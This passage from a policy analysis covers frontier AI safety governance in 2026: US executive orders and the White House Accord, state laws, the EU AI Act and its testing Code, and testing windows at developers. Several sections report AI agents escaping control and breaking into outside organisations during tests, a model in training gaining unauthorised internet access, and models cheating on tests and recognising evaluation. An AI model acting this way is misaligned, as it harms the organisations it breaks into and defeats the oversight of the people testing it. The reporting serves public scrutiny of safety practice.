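Politics may have influenced both the order and the settlement. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government put the company on a national security blacklist. No evidence connects that dispute to the June letter. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had filed for a stock-market listing after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion, and was trying to list before OpenAI. It also describes the company as heavily reliant on federal contracts, which is hard to reconcile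 with the estimate that its defence contract was worth less than three weeks' revenue. The planned listing probably gave the government more leverage, because few investors want shares in a company whose main product officials can shut down.

The government presented even this intervention as part of the race. Lutnick said the review with Anthropic supported American leadership in AI, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. An administration that wants to beat China in AI has more reason to stop a model if it thinks China's military could use it than if the model's dangers would fall mainly on the American public.

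### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six executives from Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signing followed a summer of incidents in which AI agents had escaped their developers' control. The accord calls for risk assessments, internal checks and outside reviews of what models can do and how they behave, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*. It is voluntary and appears to have no legal force. Microsoft and Amazon, which supply much of the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use, did not sign.

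The companies promised to work with independent auditors who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. They also promised to try to keep their systems from hacking "in unintended ways", according to the accord as quoted in Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. These promises are better suited to agents that escape control than to misuse, because a model that helps a customer break into a network may be working as designed.

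Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and two other senior officials, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff. It is meant to coordinate federal work so that the United States continues to lead the world in the technology, and to handle the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers and public interest groups. Trump set no timetable for the force and stated no role for it in enforcing the accord.

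The FTC chairman's membership could still matter because American law lets the commission act against companies that deceive consumers. A developer that advertised its audits and then skipped them might face a case. Neither the commission nor the Force has announced a plan to pursue such cases.

The accord had produced little else by early November. In October, NIST, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing, such as an agent getting around its operator's controls. The agencies advise developers to confirm that they have contained an agent before it resumes work, and to notify the government. Trump also asked his science advisers for a report on AI risks. The Associated Press reported on 8 November that the administration had not said how it would check whether companies were keeping their promises.

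### State laws and the attempt to override them

States have gone further than the federal government in requiring safety work. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and earn over $500 million a year. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is over 40 times the maximum in South Korea's AI Basic Act but trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. New York's RAISE Act, which imposes similar duties, takes effect in January 2027.

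An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would also have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before passing the bill. Under the law as signed, a developer must disclose what role outside evaluators played, and can lawfully report that they had none. This gives companies a reputational reason to use outside testers but sets no minimum.

The federal government has tried to limit state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposal to discourage states from regulating AI for several years. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and directing officials to withhold some broadband funding from states with rules they considered onerous. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the outcome depends on judges or Congress. The law firm Lathrop GPM (2026)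 reads the June order on frontier models as a continuation of the same policy.

A reasonable argument for one national standard is that a developer releasing the same model everywhere would otherwise have to satisfy many states at once. But El Cronista reports that Trump has also ruled out federal AI regulation, although some industry leaders have asked for it. If the courts struck down the state laws with no federal rules to replace them, developers would no longer have a legal duty to publish their assessments, only voluntary commitments.

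### The case for speed and the reply

The administration cites growth and defence to support its approach. Executive Order 14409 attributes American leadership to the industry's talent and to the government's refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". It also argues that the country should rapidly deploy the best and most secure technology against threats, because advanced AI makes the nation stronger. Trump has also called warnings about AI a "hoax".

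The defensive argument is the stronger of the two. A model that finds software flaws is valuable to hospitals, banks and utilities that want to repair their systems before attackers get something similar. Delay is harmful if a rival country or an open-weight developer will soon release an equally capable model. But this supports early access for defenders more than a quick release to everybody. Anthropic's staged release of Mythos 5 and the June order's provision for trusted partners both separate early access from general release, so a government could hurry the first and allow more time for tests before the second.

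Some criticism now comes from inside the industry. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for developers to pace the development of new models, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that decisions about high-stakes AI need verifiable evidence instead of the public's faith in institutions. This argument applies whether development should be fast or slow, since a government that wanted speed would also need to know whether its tests worked.

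The administration has a fair reason to keep some details secret. Developers can train a model to pass a test they have seen, and a public list of dangerous cyber tasks could help attackers. But the administration could publish when testers received each model, how many days they had and whether they finished before its release without revealing the tests or the tasks. Outsiders could then see whether the 30 days in the June order were becoming a normal testing period or a limit that developers rarely approached.

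## Public compute and testing duties in the European Union

Developers that sell the most capable AI models in the European Union must evaluate them for serious risks, wherever the developers are based. The EU is also paying for computing power to catch up with the United States and China. Officials run the two policies separately, but both apply when someone trains a large model on a publicly funded machine.

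### Factories and gigafactories

In February 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, launched InvestAI, which aims to mobilise €200 billion for AI. Companies and investors had already pledged €150 billion of that. The initiative set aside €20 billion for very large data centres called AI gigafactories, according to Digital Watch's *EU partners with EIB to support AI gigafactories*. The AI Continent Action Plan followed in April and aims to at least triple Europe's data centre capacity in five to seven years.

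The EU already has 19 AI factories, which are public supercomputing centres with support services for AI users. Gigafactories would be much larger, and companies would build and run most of them. The EU opened a tender for up to seven on 30 July 2026. It expects up to €10 billion from the EU and national governments and at least €20 billion from private investors, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*. The tender has two parts, called lots:

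| | Lot 1 | Lot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | up to 4 | up to 3 |
| EU money per project, phase one | up to €100 million | up to €200 million |
| Further EU money per project, phase two | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |
| Most the EU could pay in total | €2 billion | €3 billion |
| Deadline for bids | 4 February 2027 | 3 December 2026 |

The first-phase amounts add up to €1 billion, which is probably why *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) describes only about €1 billion as committed. The EU would pay at most €5 billion, so national governments would have to provide the other half of the public money. Even the full €30 billion (about $34 billion) is less than 5 per cent of what the four big American technology companies planned to spend in 2026.

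Most of the public support pays for computing time rather than construction. National governments will buy this time from the chosen sites together with EuroHPC JU, the joint undertaking through which the EU and member states buy supercomputers. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) calls this guaranteed demand. The purchases give investors a reliable customer for sites that cost at least €4 billion to €5 billion each.

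EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) requires a gigafactory to have at least three to four times as many advanced AI processors as Europe's most powerful AI factories. ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* gives a lower requirement for phase one, so the higher one presumably applies to finished sites. If the benchmark is JUPITER, a German supercomputer with about 24,000 Nvidia chips, a finished site would have 72,000 to 96,000. Four sites with 72,000 chips each and three with 96,000 each would have 576,000 in total. If each chip were as fast as a B200, that would be about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, less than Epoch AI's median estimate for OpenAI alone in December 2025.

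EuroHPC JU had not chosen any gigafactories by the end of November 2026. Earlier that month it had extended the deadline for Lot 1 to February 2027, to give all member states time to finish their budget procedures. Construction is due to start in 2027, and each site must begin operating within 18 months of the contract signing, so the first may not operate until late 2028.

The EU presents its AI gigafactory plan as a way to close the gap with the United States and China, according to the Associated Press' *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026). But the published requirements cover processors, power, efficiency and construction dates, so they give developers no direct reason to shorten safety tests. The same is true of Britain's compute target.

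### Who could use the machines

The intended users are European start-ups, larger companies, universities and public authorities, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, an EU website. If public money buys computing time in proportion to its share of the investment, governments would control about a third of the capacity. The consortia could sell the rest, and one large developer might rent most of it.

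The programme could therefore give more organisations access to large machines while putting more of Europe's compute in a few places. Eighteen of the 27 member states have signed the agreement to buy computing time jointly. A government's funding commitment lapses if no site in its country wins, according to EuroHPC JU's guidance for applicants. This makes it easier for a consortium to bid in a country whose government can afford a large contribution. A project can spread its facilities across several countries, but splitting the chips would make it harder to train one large model on them.

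Existing sites may have an advantage too. Before the tender opened, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen hinted that countries with AI factories could get priority, according to Digital Watch's *Europe prepares formal call for AI Gigafactory projects*. Finland, for example, wants to expand its LUMI supercomputer into a gigafactory.

European ownership is also uncertain. The KI Bundesverband (2026), a German AI industry association, wants EuroHPC JU to exclude consortia in which non-European cloud companies have a dominant or controlling position. Its members would benefit from less American competition, but the concern is reasonable because chips in Europe can still have foreign owners. Excluding American cloud companies wouldn't remove the dependence on American chips, since the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure hardware for the sites.

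The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform says that AI developed in the gigafactories will follow EU standards on safety and security, but it doesn't say who will check. However, the EU's AI Act already imposes testing duties for large models, and using a gigafactory could easily bring a developer within the Act's scope.

### Which models the law covers

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, a tenth of the threshold in South Korea's AI Basic Act. At the 40 per cent efficiency used in the South Korean estimate, a team with 1,000 B200 chips would cross the European threshold in less than six months, and a gigafactory with 96,000 in a day and a half.

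Unlike a start-up in South Korea's contest, one that wins time on a European supercomputer could therefore have to test its model for dangerous capabilities, even if its grant agreement has no terms on safety.

This link depends on the threshold staying low. The chairs who led the drafting of the EU's safety guidance assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warn that hundreds of models may soon exceed 10²⁵ operations, and suggest raising the threshold or using measures of capability. Either change would let the Commission focus on the most dangerous models, but could release many gigafactory users from the duty to test.

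Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of systemic-risk models must also:

- evaluate the model, including through adversarial tests that try to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- record and report serious incidents
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

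Making the weights public doesn't exempt a company from these duties. They can therefore apply to open-weight models like Kimi K3, but only if the Chinese developer offers its model on the EU market.

### What the Omnibus postponed

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. (Companies have longer to bring models already on the market into line.) The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law adopted in 2026 to simplify the AI Act, delayed a different group of duties:

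| Part of the AI Act | Examples | When the duties apply | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models, including systemic-risk models | the models behind chatbots and agents | since August 2025 | none |
| High-risk uses | hiring, credit scoring, policing | December 2027 | 16 months |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | medical devices, machinery | August 2028 | 12 months |

The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, arguing that the technical standards companies needed were late and that complying without them would be costly and uncertain. The proposal was also part of a wider effort to reduce regulation, after Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness blamed complex rules for holding back innovation. Digital rights groups objected that people whom AI systems reject for a job or a loan would have to wait longer for protection. Companies that had already prepared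 would also gain less from their preparation.

The argument about standards is stronger, because it is hard to design a test without knowing what will count as passing. But it is a better reason for delaying the duties until the standards are ready than for reducing the duties. It also doesn't explain why officials couldn't have finished the standards sooner.

The Omnibus is one of the clearest cases so far of a government postponing legally required testing partly to promote growth. It gives companies that sell high-risk systems more time before they must test them and show that they meet the Act's requirements. The delay affects whether a hiring tool is accurate or fair more than whether a frontier model can help somebody make a biological weapon. The duty to evaluate frontier models remained in force throughout.

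### Twenty business days

The Act doesn't specify how long an evaluation should take. The details are in the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which companies can follow to show that they comply with the law. Under the Code, evaluators should have enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. It gives "a period of at least 20 business days" as an example that is appropriate for most risks and methods.

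That is four working weeks, or 28 calendar days. The 30 days in the American executive order of June 2026 are a maximum, whereas the European figure is an example of a reasonable minimum. A company that allows less time would have to justify it if the Commission asked.

The Code's other provisions make it harder to fill those weeks with cheap tests:

| Resource | What the Code asks for |
|---|---|
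| Compute | enough for long tests, parallel runs and repeats |
| Staff | adequate numbers, with technical skill and knowledge of the risk |
| Engineering | support to find bugs or refusals that make a model look weaker than it is |
| Access | the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate, and technical details such as its written reasoning |
| Elicitation | at least the skill that likely attackers would have |

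Companies must also use qualified external evaluators who don't depend on them financially, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is no more dangerous than an earlier one that has passed an assessment. The second is for a company that searches early but can't find anyone qualified, for example after a public call that stays open for 20 business days. That company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

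Four kinds of risk always need assessment: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and large-scale manipulation. If one small team spent 20 business days on each in turn, testing would take 16 weeks. Four teams working in parallel could finish in four weeks, so how long full testing delays a release depends partly on the number of skilled evaluators.

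During the drafting, industry groups complained that detailed requirements could take resources away from safety work, which is a real danger if staff spend their time filling in forms. But the final Code leaves companies a good deal of freedom. They can reuse earlier results that are still appropriate, and many of the requirements depend on words like "adequate" and "appropriate". Small companies can also write shorter reports and ask for help finding evaluators.

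That freedom makes it hard to say what a company must spend. The Code requires management to oversee the people, money, information and compute allocated to risk work. The European Commission's report *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses that duty in less depth than it analyses who is responsible for each risk.

### Pressure to release

A company that follows the Code can't release a model or continue developing it unless it has judged the risks acceptable, with a margin for error. At least one executive who monitors risk must have no responsibility for research or products. In terms of Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model, this gives testing to someone the company doesn't judge by the launch date, although the same chief executive may still be in charge of both testing and launches.

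The company itself decides whether to release a model. It must give the Commission's AI Office a report on the model by the time of release, but it doesn't have to wait for a reply. The report can arrive up to 15 business days after release if the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith and receives an interim version explaining why the risks are acceptable. A model could therefore be on sale for three weeks before officials see the full test results. The Code allows this delay explicitly to make launches easier.

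The Code is unusual in covering political pressure. Companies must describe whether and how outsiders, including governments, influence their decisions to develop or release models. In the report to the AI Office on each model, they must also disclose whether such input affected the decision to go ahead. If a minister with a growth target pressed a developer for an early launch, the developer would have to tell the AI Office. The requirement doesn't forbid such pressure, and the public summary doesn't have to mention it.

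A foreign government could also keep information from the AI Office. Companies must provide unredacted reports unless national security laws require redactions. The US government has asked American developers to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute, which suggests that it might one day want them to withhold test results from the AI Office.

The reports could give researchers the best available record of how much developers invest in testing, because they must describe the access and other resources that internal and external evaluators received. The AI Office could use them to check whether testing changed after a company won public compute or as a rival's launch approached. Outsiders probably can't do this, because companies have to publish only a summary, and only when publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

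### Who has signed

The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed all of *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Of the five developers whose compute Epoch AI estimated, only Meta is not on the list. Mistral signed, even though its co-founder had warned that the AI Act could kill the company. Moonshot and DeepSeek are not on the list either.

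A company that doesn't sign the Code must still comply with the Act, but it can choose another way to show compliance. It could argue that ten days of testing were enough without having to explain why it departed from the Code's example. Signing isn't conclusive proof of compliance. Many signatories, such as IBM and several small European companies, have probably not trained a model that the safety chapter covers.

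### The first requests for information

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from model providers, evaluate their models itself, order changes and restrict sales in the EU. It can fine providers up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). For a developer with $5 billion in yearly sales, 3 per cent would be $150 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation in California. An industry specialist quoted by Help Net Security expects corrective orders to be more common than large fines in the first year, and thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt more than a fine.

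The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. The earlier date is more likely because Mätzler represents providers and deals with the AI Office directly, and 29 August was a Saturday.

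The first of two sets of requests asked about safety, security, independent external evaluations and how companies monitor models after release. The Commission hasn't named its recipients, but they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The second set went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks. Some news reports combine the two sets and say that over 30 companies received questions about safety, which probably overstates how many developers' testing the AI Office is examining.

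The news site Arab48 (2026) reported that the Commission was reviewing the replies in October, and noted that a request doesn't prove a violation. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission was also advising companies on how to evaluate models and how long evaluation takes. By early December, the Commission had announced no breach of the testing duties and no fine. The lack of such announcements after four months of enforcement is weak evidence that companies are testing properly, since the AI Office may still be checking.

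The AI Office has limited staff for that work. Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* reports that it added 38 people before enforcement began. The Code's chairs wanted 100 people in its safety unit and 200 working on the Act in total. They recommended copying Britain's AI Security Institute, which recruits technical specialists from leading developers and pays them more than usual government salaries. European officials have the legal powers that the British institute lacks but may have fewer people who can repeat a difficult test.

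### Models that never reach the market

Before the summer's incidents became public, OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. The OpenAI incident involved internal testing. 张颖 (2026), in *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野*, argues that unreleased models may fall outside the Act, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used for research and development before they reach the market.

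Virkkunen says the rules cover a model's whole life. The Code supports this view for companies that signed it, because they promise to assess risks during development as well as before release. But the promise is meant to help them comply with the Act, whose duties apply to models on the market, so a company could dispute how the promise applies to a model it never intends to sell. A court or clearer guidance may have to settle such a dispute.

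The gap matters more as companies use unreleased models for their own research. A developer under pressure to keep up with competitors could use a new model internally for months before formal release testing begins. The 20 business days would then protect customers, but not anyone already harmed by an agent that escaped during development.

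## How testing time and resources have changed at frontier developers

Frontier developers rarely publish the date on which testers received a model, so evidence about how long testing takes comes from a few system cards (the reports that accompany new models), papers on evaluation and press accounts. According to these sources, testers had six months with OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, but only days or weeks with most models since early 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their training and releases in the second half of 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside organisations during tests.

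### From months to days

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to assess its models. The company used to allow months, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers had six months for GPT-4 and sometimes less than a week for newer models. The Financial Times's eight sources said testing had become less thorough and had fewer resources, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025).

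OpenAI told the Financial Times that it needed less time because it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating tests. This is plausible for tests that a computer can run and mark. It is a weaker answer to another complaint in City AM's account, that OpenAI no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons. Some of the most informative tests for such risks involve novices or specialists, whose work automation can't speed up much. The Financial Times had eight sources, all anonymous, and OpenAI could have answered them more convincingly with figures for testing days and staff.

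Anthropic has also given outsiders little time. External evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and one with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). A footnote gives the Sonnet 4.5 period as less than a week for two of the evaluators, Britain's AISI and the independent testing organisation Apollo Research.

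Charnock and colleagues note that in 2025 some evaluators got longer testing windows and could read a model's written reasoning, though windows of days were still more typical than weeks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that independent organisations rarely get access more than a few weeks before launch. It describes the work of AISI and its American counterpart on OpenAI and Anthropic models as examples of deeper access.

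In late July 2026, some testers said they were getting far less time to test models than before, in some cases days instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. They did not name the models.

| Model or period | Testers | Documented time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, released March 2023 | testers for OpenAI | six months | City AM, citing the Financial Times |
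| OpenAI models, early 2025 | staff and outside groups | days, sometimes less than a week | City AM, citing the Financial Times |
| Claude Sonnet 4, May 2025 | external evaluators | one week | Charnock and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | external evaluators, including AISI and Apollo | one week or less | Charnock and colleagues |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | governments, private testers and Anthropic's staff | thousands of hours in total, dates unpublished | Anthropic |
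| Unnamed frontier models, July 2026 | outside testers | days instead of weeks in some cases | Axios |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | AISI and CAISI | results published a week after release | AISI and CAISI |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | AISI | no access before release | ITPro |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | AISI | access before release, length unpublished | AISI |

These entries are good evidence that testing windows have been short since early 2025, but weaker evidence that they have steadily shortened. Only one entry is older than 2025, and none of the 2026 entries gives an exact number of days for testing a named model before its release. The entry for Mythos 5.1 may have more to do with American security policy than with commercial hurry.

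More frequent releases complicate the comparison. A company that tests one model for 26 weeks spends more time on testing than one that tests ten models for a week each. But if each of the ten is a small step from the last, testers can reuse much of their earlier work, and a week may be enough for most of the models. The danger is that the company also allows only a week when a model is a large step from the last.

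### What a day of testing is worth

Testers with one to three weeks can usually find only obvious problems, according to Charnock and colleagues. They can try basic prompts, run public benchmarks and make simple attempts to get past the safeguards. They rarely have time to design a new test, build software that lets a model carry out tasks with many steps, or repeat a test that failed for technical reasons. These limits make them more likely to miss a dangerous capability. More time also lets testers rerun, and possibly correct, a result that made a model look more dangerous than it is.

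A longer testing window can delay the launch, and the developer's staff have to spend more time supervising the testers. The model may also change in that time. If testers spend four weeks on an early checkpoint while the developer keeps training it, their results may not apply to the version that customers get. A shorter test of the final version could then be more useful, though ideally testers would be able to do both.

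Rate limits can greatly reduce how much testing outside groups can do in the time they are given. Axios reports that outside testers often share a single connection to a model, with capped usage. If four groups equally share a connection that allows 1,000 test runs a day, each gets 1,250 runs in five days. If the model does something dangerous once in every 2,000 runs on average, each group has a 46 per cent chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. A group with the connection to itself would get 5,000 runs in the same five days and have a 92 per cent chance.

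The number of testers matters too. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). Three people could have worked the same number of days in one week. Extra staff help less with work that has to happen in order, such as a trial in which novices learn a laboratory method.

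The depth of access also affects how much testers can do in a day. Testers who can see the probability that a model gives to each possible next word need fewer runs to estimate how often it would produce a dangerous answer. If they can fine-tune the model, they can also check whether it is able to do what it refuses to do. Developers have some reason to be cautious, because both kinds of access could expose trade secrets, and leaked instructions for getting past safeguards would help attackers. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks by keeping the model on their own servers, limiting accounts and logging what testers do.

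Meanwhile, tests are getting longer and require more compute. Anthropic argued in a paper published on 13 November that single questions and refusal rates may not show how a model behaves as a conversation develops, according to Kumari in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A conversation with ten exchanges needs ten answers, whereas a single-question test needs one, so the same compute covers at most about a tenth as many cases. Even if developers had kept the testing window at one week, testers would have covered fewer cases each year unless their compute had also grown.

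New cyber tests can also be expensive to build. Models now score so highly on many existing benchmarks that the results no longer distinguish between them. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that clients had asked for a harder benchmark in which models must find serious, unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, he would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Buying information about 41 flaws, the number of known flaws in the ExploitBench test of Kimi K3, would cost about $2 million to $4 million, or 20 to 40 per cent of the yearly budget of the American government's testing centre.

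Testers also need time to interpret what they find. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models increasingly cheat on tests and can recognise when someone is evaluating them. A good result may therefore mean that a model is safe or that it behaved well because it noticed the test. Telling the two apart takes extra experiments, which are likely to be among the first things a tester with four days drops.

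Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, argues that release is no longer the most important checkpoint, because a capable model that pursues the wrong goals could do damage during training or internal tests. If he is right, two more weeks of testing before a launch would come too late to prevent some of the worst outcomes. Developers would have to do some of the testing before they give a model tools or let their own staff use it.

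### Staff and compute for safety

OpenAI made the most specific promise of compute for safety. In July 2023 it said that over the next four years it would devote 20 per cent of the compute it had already secured to research on controlling AI much more capable than people. It gave the work to a new Superalignment team. Both of the team's leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received the promised compute and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.

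OpenAI's pledge covered 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by a set date, so the pledged share of its total would shrink as the company acquired more. If OpenAI's compute had doubled every year, the pledged amount would have been 5 per cent of the total two years later. The pledge was also for long-term research, so breaking it doesn't show that OpenAI cut testing before releases. But OpenAI published no yearly amounts, and outsiders had no way to check its progress until staff began to leave.

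OpenAI has also disbanded other safety teams and allegedly scaled back safety measures, according to a New Yorker profile based on more than 100 interviews and internal documents. The Decoder summarises the profile in *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. Altman said so many safety researchers had left because his "vibes" didn't fit much of the traditional work in the field.

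David Robinson, who led OpenAI's work on safety transparency and left in 2026 after more than three years, criticises the company for fixing problems only when they appear. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* reports his view that OpenAI and its rivals work with far less redundancy and rigour than nuclear engineering or aviation. Former employees may be biased against their employer, but OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack fits his description, since it added many of its strictest controls only after its agents had broken into another company.

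OpenAI's new safety monitoring adds about 20 per cent to its compute costs, according to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). This figure is unrelated to the 2023 pledge, although the percentage is the same. Monitoring checks a model's actions while it works, so its cost grows with use, unlike that of a test run once before release.

If the monitoring overhead applied to only a tenth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI was using in December 2025, it would take up about 35,000 H100-equivalents. That is roughly five times the computing power of all the chips South Korea's science ministry lends to the three teams still in its contest. The overhead is ongoing, and OpenAI could reduce it later by monitoring fewer systems.

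Anthropic has moved people as well as compute. In 2026 it transferred dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from teams that train and run its models. In November it announced that more than 100 others would follow, including senior technical leaders. Mathur gives these numbers in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, but not the size of the teams these people left. The transfers are better evidence of a shift in resources than new hiring would be, because each person who moves stops doing capability work. The numbers don't show how many of these people will test models. Some will protect model weights from theft, and Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

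Published safety frameworks give little help in tracking changes in testing time and resources. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn largely from aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. The scores ran from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A framework that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so most companies could improve theirs considerably by borrowing from the others. Seven frameworks scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic's described in detail a role like that of an executive in charge of risk. The scores measure what companies have written down, and a company may do more or less than its framework promises.

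### Rules that depend on rivals

In December 2025 METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks included conditions for halting a release and eight included conditions for halting development. Exceptions can weaken these rules, and some depend on what competitors do.

OpenAI added a provision about competitors' releases when it updated its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, four days after the Financial Times report. The company wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the rival has released such a system, judge that its own change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

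A reasonable argument for the clause is that if anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model prevent less harm but still lead to refusals for honest customers. Governments would also learn from the public announcement that standards were slipping.

The weak point is the word "meaningfully". Suppose one company's unsafe model raises the yearly chance of a serious attack to 5 per cent, and four other companies then relax their safeguards, each adding half a percentage point. Each of the four could call its own addition small, but together they would raise the chance to 7 per cent. The requirement to keep stronger safeguards than the rival doesn't prevent this, because all four can lower theirs to just above those of the least careful company. Stelling and colleagues found that several frameworks measure risk relative to competitors, and warned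 that this could weaken standards across the industry over time.

The clause concerns safeguards, not the length of tests. It could still affect testing, because a company that requires weaker safeguards needs less evidence that they work. OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced using the clause.

In February 2026 Anthropic changed a more basic rule, its promise to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Under version 3.0 of its policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This closely resembles the Armstrong race model, in which the leader's caution also depends on the size of its lead.

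Such rules mean that a national programme can indirectly affect a foreign developer's safety work. If a government helps a domestic company catch up and the company releases a powerful model with weak safeguards, OpenAI could have grounds to relax its own. Even if the company only closes the gap, Anthropic could lose the lead that its policy treats as a condition for pausing. Neither the government nor the company would need to intend these effects, and no national programme is known to have had them so far. Kimi K3 partly fits the first case because it has weak cyber safeguards, but it was less capable than the leading American models.

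### The pauses of 2026

By the end of September 2026, four large developers had disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations during tests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the cases. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that its models had broken into three organisations. Meta's Muse broke into one company during tests by an outside security firm. After an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, Google disclosed in September that Gemini had broken into three companies in May.

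These tests all measured what the models could do, so more testing would not automatically have made anyone safer. A team might connect a capable model to the wrong network because it is rushed, or because its containment is poor even when it has plenty of time. Extra time helps only if some of it is spent securing the test environment.

OpenAI described its first response in August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It said it was slowing down because of the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities in OpenAI's own framework. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts, on models it intended to deploy. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that it also held back its largest planned training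 run. That run resumed on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

In the second, broader stop, OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training gained limited access to the internet on 20 September, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The company has since built a control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. On 28 September it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of unauthorised behaviour. The same day, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run.

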